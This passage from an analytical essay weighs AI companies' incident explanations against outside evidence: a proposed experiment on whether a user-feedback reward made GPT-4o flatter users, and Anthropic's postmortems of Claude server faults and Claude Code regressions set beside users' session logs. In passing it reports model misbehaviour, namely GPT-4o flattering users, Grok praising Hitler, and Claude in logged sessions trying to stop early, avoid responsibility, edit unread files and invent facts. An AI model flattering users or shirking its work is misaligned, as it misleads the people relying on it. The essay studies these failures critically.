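If the added reward was the main cause, flattery should have risen sharply between the first two periods and remained fairly common in the third. If the "vibe" line was enough by itself, replies from the first period should be about as flattering as those from the second. The group would ask its own models the users' original questions and check whether flattery rose and fell in the same way across the four conditions.

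The comparison would be rough because people mostly saved the replies they found ridiculous, so screenshots can't give reliable rates. Users who happened to ask similar questions in several periods and kept all the answers would be a better source. The rollback took about 24 hours, so some replies from that Monday and Tuesday would be hard to assign to either version. A good match would favor training over the prompt as the explanation, but it would not by itself show that the user-feedback reward, rather than another April change, was responsible.

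### If the experiment fails

If the added reward doesn't make the open model more flattering, it was not enough to cause flattery in that model, with those votes and at those shares. OpenAI could still be right, because GPT-4o was a different model and the company had different ratings.

Suppose the experiment has a 70% chance of succeeding if OpenAI's explanation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong, since user feedback can cause flattery in other models whatever happened in April 2025. With these invented numbers, someone who was 50% confident in the explanation should move to about 58% after a success and about 38% after a failure. Confidence could change much more if the explanation matched when flattery rose and fell in the saved replies, because a wrong explanation would be less likely to predict that timing.

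A failure to find an effect would count for more if the experiment could clearly have detected one, so the group should train one more version with a reward for flattery itself. If the graders can't tell that version from the others, something is wrong with the test. If they can, and the user-feedback reward still has no effect in several larger models, even when it makes up a large share of the total reward, it becomes hard to believe that this reward alone caused the flattery. The flattery would still need an explanation, since saved replies and OpenAI's admission establish that it happened.

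## How two detailed Anthropic accounts compared with users' evidence

The accounts from OpenAI and xAI left out most of what outsiders would need to test them. Anthropic has twice published much more. In September 2025 it explained three faults in the servers that run its Claude models, and in April 2026 it explained three faults in Claude Code, its programming tool. In both cases Claude did worse work than usual but did not act harmfully or deceptively, so Anthropic had less to lose by being candid than xAI did when Grok praised Hitler. In the 2026 case, users had also kept detailed logs that can be compared with the company's explanation.

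### Three server faults in August 2025

From August 5, 2025, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. At the peak, in one hour on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

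On August 25, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining fault affected how Claude chose its words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), then picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic's software used a fast approximation to find the most likely tokens. An error in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this approximation return completely wrong results. Whether the error appeared depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

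A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the compiler error. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Their diagnosis was incomplete even though they had complete access to the system. Anthropic later confirmed that the error had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reported that it could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4.

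Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

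Anthropic's first public explanation, a notice quoted by Willison, blamed one rollout of server software for 56.5 hours of poorer quality in Opus 4.1 and said that Opus 4 had the same problem. The later account added Sonnet 4 and two more faults.

| Anthropic's claim | What users could check | What depended on Anthropic's records |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted output | Stray characters in saved replies, with their dates | How many replies it affected |
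| Misrouting | Runs of poor replies, which could have other causes | Which server answered, and the shares affected |
| Compiler error | Whether a short test program shown in the account triggers it on the same chips and software | Whether it spoiled any particular reply |
| No reduction in quality because of demand | Nothing directly | Server settings and internal decisions |

The corrupted output was the easiest to check. A Thai greeting in an English answer from August 26 would support Anthropic's account, while many such answers from Opus 4.1 in mid-September would contradict its dates. Anthropic said this fault did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so customers who reached Claude through those services should have seen no such answers.

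Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, and that bugs alone had caused the problems. Users could not verify either claim from the model's replies, and finding three bugs does not rule out another cause.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In Claude Code, Claude reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands, often for long periods without supervision. The software around the model affects how well Claude does this. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, described three faults, all in that software.

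On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before acting, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude had sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic says it reversed the change on April 7, after users complained.

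On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly erased Claude's earlier reasoning. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, so that the session would resume faster. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less of its reasoning for earlier decisions. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage limits faster, because the software could reuse less stored text. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

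Whether users encountered this bug depended on their habits. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 idle sessions on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time in sessions like these than in new ones. Someone who started a new session for every task might never have encountered the bug.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (its requests to open a file or run a command) and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing. When it later ran a broader set of tests, deleting prompt lines one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. Of the three changes, the limit was the only one for which Anthropic published a measured effect, and it did not name the test.

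Outsiders could check more of this than of OpenAI's account. Claude Code runs on users' computers, and some users had found its prompts in the program's files, so anyone who kept the April 16 version could look for the line. Anthropic also said the faults had not affected its API, so a researcher could have given the same models the same line through the API and measured the result.

One such check may have contradicted Anthropic's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported that a Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after the company announced their removal. InfoQ did not say which version the user was running, and an old copy of the program would still contain the instructions.

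### What the session logs recorded

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, had published much more detailed evidence on April 2, three weeks before Anthropic's account. Her complaint analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report, including its closing plea to "give me back my ability to think". The files came from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who posted the report's full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

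Its main finding is that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between January 30 and February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Claude wrote the analysis, which is a reason to check the numbers, but anyone with the logs could repeat the count.

The count also helps test a rival explanation in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), that people had become used to Claude and started noticing its flaws. That could explain why Vanik swore at Claude more often, but it would not by itself make Claude open fewer files.

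A change in Vanik's work might explain Claude's worse performance, though. The report's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the early period and about 14,900 in the later one. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, one commenter suggested that his agents had written so much code so quickly that it had become impossible to maintain. If so, Claude could have done worse without any change at Anthropic.

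Another widely repeated figure is much weaker evidence. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and it fired 173 times after March 8 but never before. However, he wrote it in response to this behavior, adding each phrase after a specific incident. Unless he also ran the finished script on his older logs, the lack of earlier detections is little evidence that Claude's behavior changed. The report's counts are also inconsistent, since its breakdown by type adds up to only 149, while its daily counts add up to 176 even though they cover only some of the projects.

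The report is least convincing about the cause. It linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users, which took effect between March 5 and March 12. But the report also estimated that the reasoning had already become 67% shorter by late February.

It also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to how busy its servers were. As evidence, it reported that typical reasoning length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after the change, compared with 2.6-fold before. But the hour with the longest typical reasoning had only 13 samples, and the next longest had 50. Without those two hours, the variation after the change is also about 2.6-fold, so the hourly data gives little support for rationing.

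Other outside tests could mislead too. On April 12, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. A commenter on Hacker News cited an independent tracker that showed no problem, but a tracker that opens a new session for each test would miss a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

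### What Anthropic's staff denied

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power. They had some reason to, because on March 26 the company had announced that people would use up their session limits faster at busy times, "to manage growing demand".

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered Laurenzo on April 6. He wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that hiding Claude's reasoning changed only what users saw. He named two changes that could have affected the reasoning itself. On February 9, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. He called the complaint "a fairly clear default effort issue" and closed it.

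*An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports Laurenzo's reply that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests. Cherny then read five conversations from another user and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected adaptive thinking. The lower default could not explain those errors, because this user had set effort to high throughout. Cherny did not mention the bug that erased earlier reasoning, which had been live for 11 days when he first replied. He probably did not know about it, since Anthropic says it took the company more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

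On X, Cherny answered the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code with "This is false." On April 11, his colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. Both denied deliberate or secret degradation, which is different from denying that quality had fallen. Cherny had openly acknowledged changes that might make Claude think less. But one day after Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude forgetful, Shihipar also said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. It is unclear from VentureBeat's summary which claims he meant.

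Users understandably took these replies as a denial that anything was wrong. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. In its April 23 account, Anthropic conceded that quality had fallen but still denied intent: "We never intentionally degrade our models."

That sentence is true of the effort setting only in a narrow sense. Anthropic did not alter the model's weights, but it deliberately chose a setting that had been slightly less intelligent in its own tests. It thought the gain in speed justified this, but later called the choice "the wrong tradeoff".

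Anthropic's reasons for the decision are harder to check. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cherny had emphasized complaints that Claude used too many tokens. The April account emphasized delays. Less reasoning also saves Anthropic computing power, and the company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. All of these could have influenced the decision, and users can't tell from their logs how much each one mattered.

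### Where the logs and the account disagree

InfoQ wrote that the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely with the three causes" in Anthropic's account. The dates support this only in part.

| Change | When it was in effect | Overlap with Laurenzo's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking, which the April account does not list | From February 9 | All but the first ten days |
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | The last four weeks |
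| Bug that erased reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The last week |
| Length limit | April 16 to 20 | None |

Claude's ratio of files read to edits fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the earliest fault in Anthropic's account. Adaptive thinking or Vanik's changing workload could have caused the fall. The ratio was also unstable before anyone complained, falling from 21.8 to 6.3 at the start of February, during what the report calls the good period. The logs are good evidence that Claude's behavior changed in these projects, and when, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

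The user whose conversations Cherny read remembered first seeing a glaring error on March 20, when Claude invented part of a code identifier. None of Anthropic's three faults explains it, since effort was already at high and the erasure bug began six days later. But language models make mistakes like this even when nothing is broken, so one example is weak evidence of a fourth fault.

Users' evidence was stronger on how long Anthropic stored text for reuse. Sean Swanson, another Claude Code user, analyzed 119,866 requests and found that around March 6 the storage time for most stored text had dropped from an hour to five minutes. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the change was deliberate but disputed that it was a step backward. Swanson had correctly identified the change and its date without access to internal records.

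*Thinking Depth Regression*, an outside engineer's analysis updated throughout April, had treated the shorter storage time as a cause of faster-draining usage limits. After reading Anthropic's account, the engineer decided that the erasure bug was responsible instead. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) now concludes that its "causal stories were overfit to accurate behavioral data". That is a fair criticism of much of the users' evidence, but the engineer concedes too much here, because a bug introduced on March 26 cannot have caused a change on March 6 that Anthropic had already acknowledged. The change and the bug may both have drained users' limits, at different times.

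Anthropic's dates also helped outsiders find a possible error in its account. Anthropic wrote that the lower default effort ended on April 7. According to VentureBeat, the public changelog for that day lists business customers and people who pay by use, but not individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Either the changelog was incomplete or those subscribers kept the lower setting after April 7. If Anthropic had written only that it had "since restored" the setting, nobody could have noticed the discrepancy.

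### Why two accounts cannot give a success rate

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it does not typically share so much technical detail. An engineer pointed out in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that the company's 2026 account came about seven weeks after the first change. That account also followed weeks of public complaints. So both accounts concern incidents that many users noticed and Anthropic decided to explain. This comparison can't include any other incidents that nobody noticed or whose cause Anthropic never found.

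Suppose a company has 20 incidents and correctly diagnoses ten of them, but publishes detailed accounts only of the five whose causes it has confirmed by experiment. Every published account is right, even though only half of the company's diagnoses are. The opposite bias can arise if a company publishes mainly when angry customers force it to explain an incident before it has finished investigating.

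Most of what Anthropic said about causes also still rests on its own word, so the two cases cannot both count as confirmed successes. Both come from a single company and involve faults in software and prompts, which a company can test much more easily than the training changes that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery.
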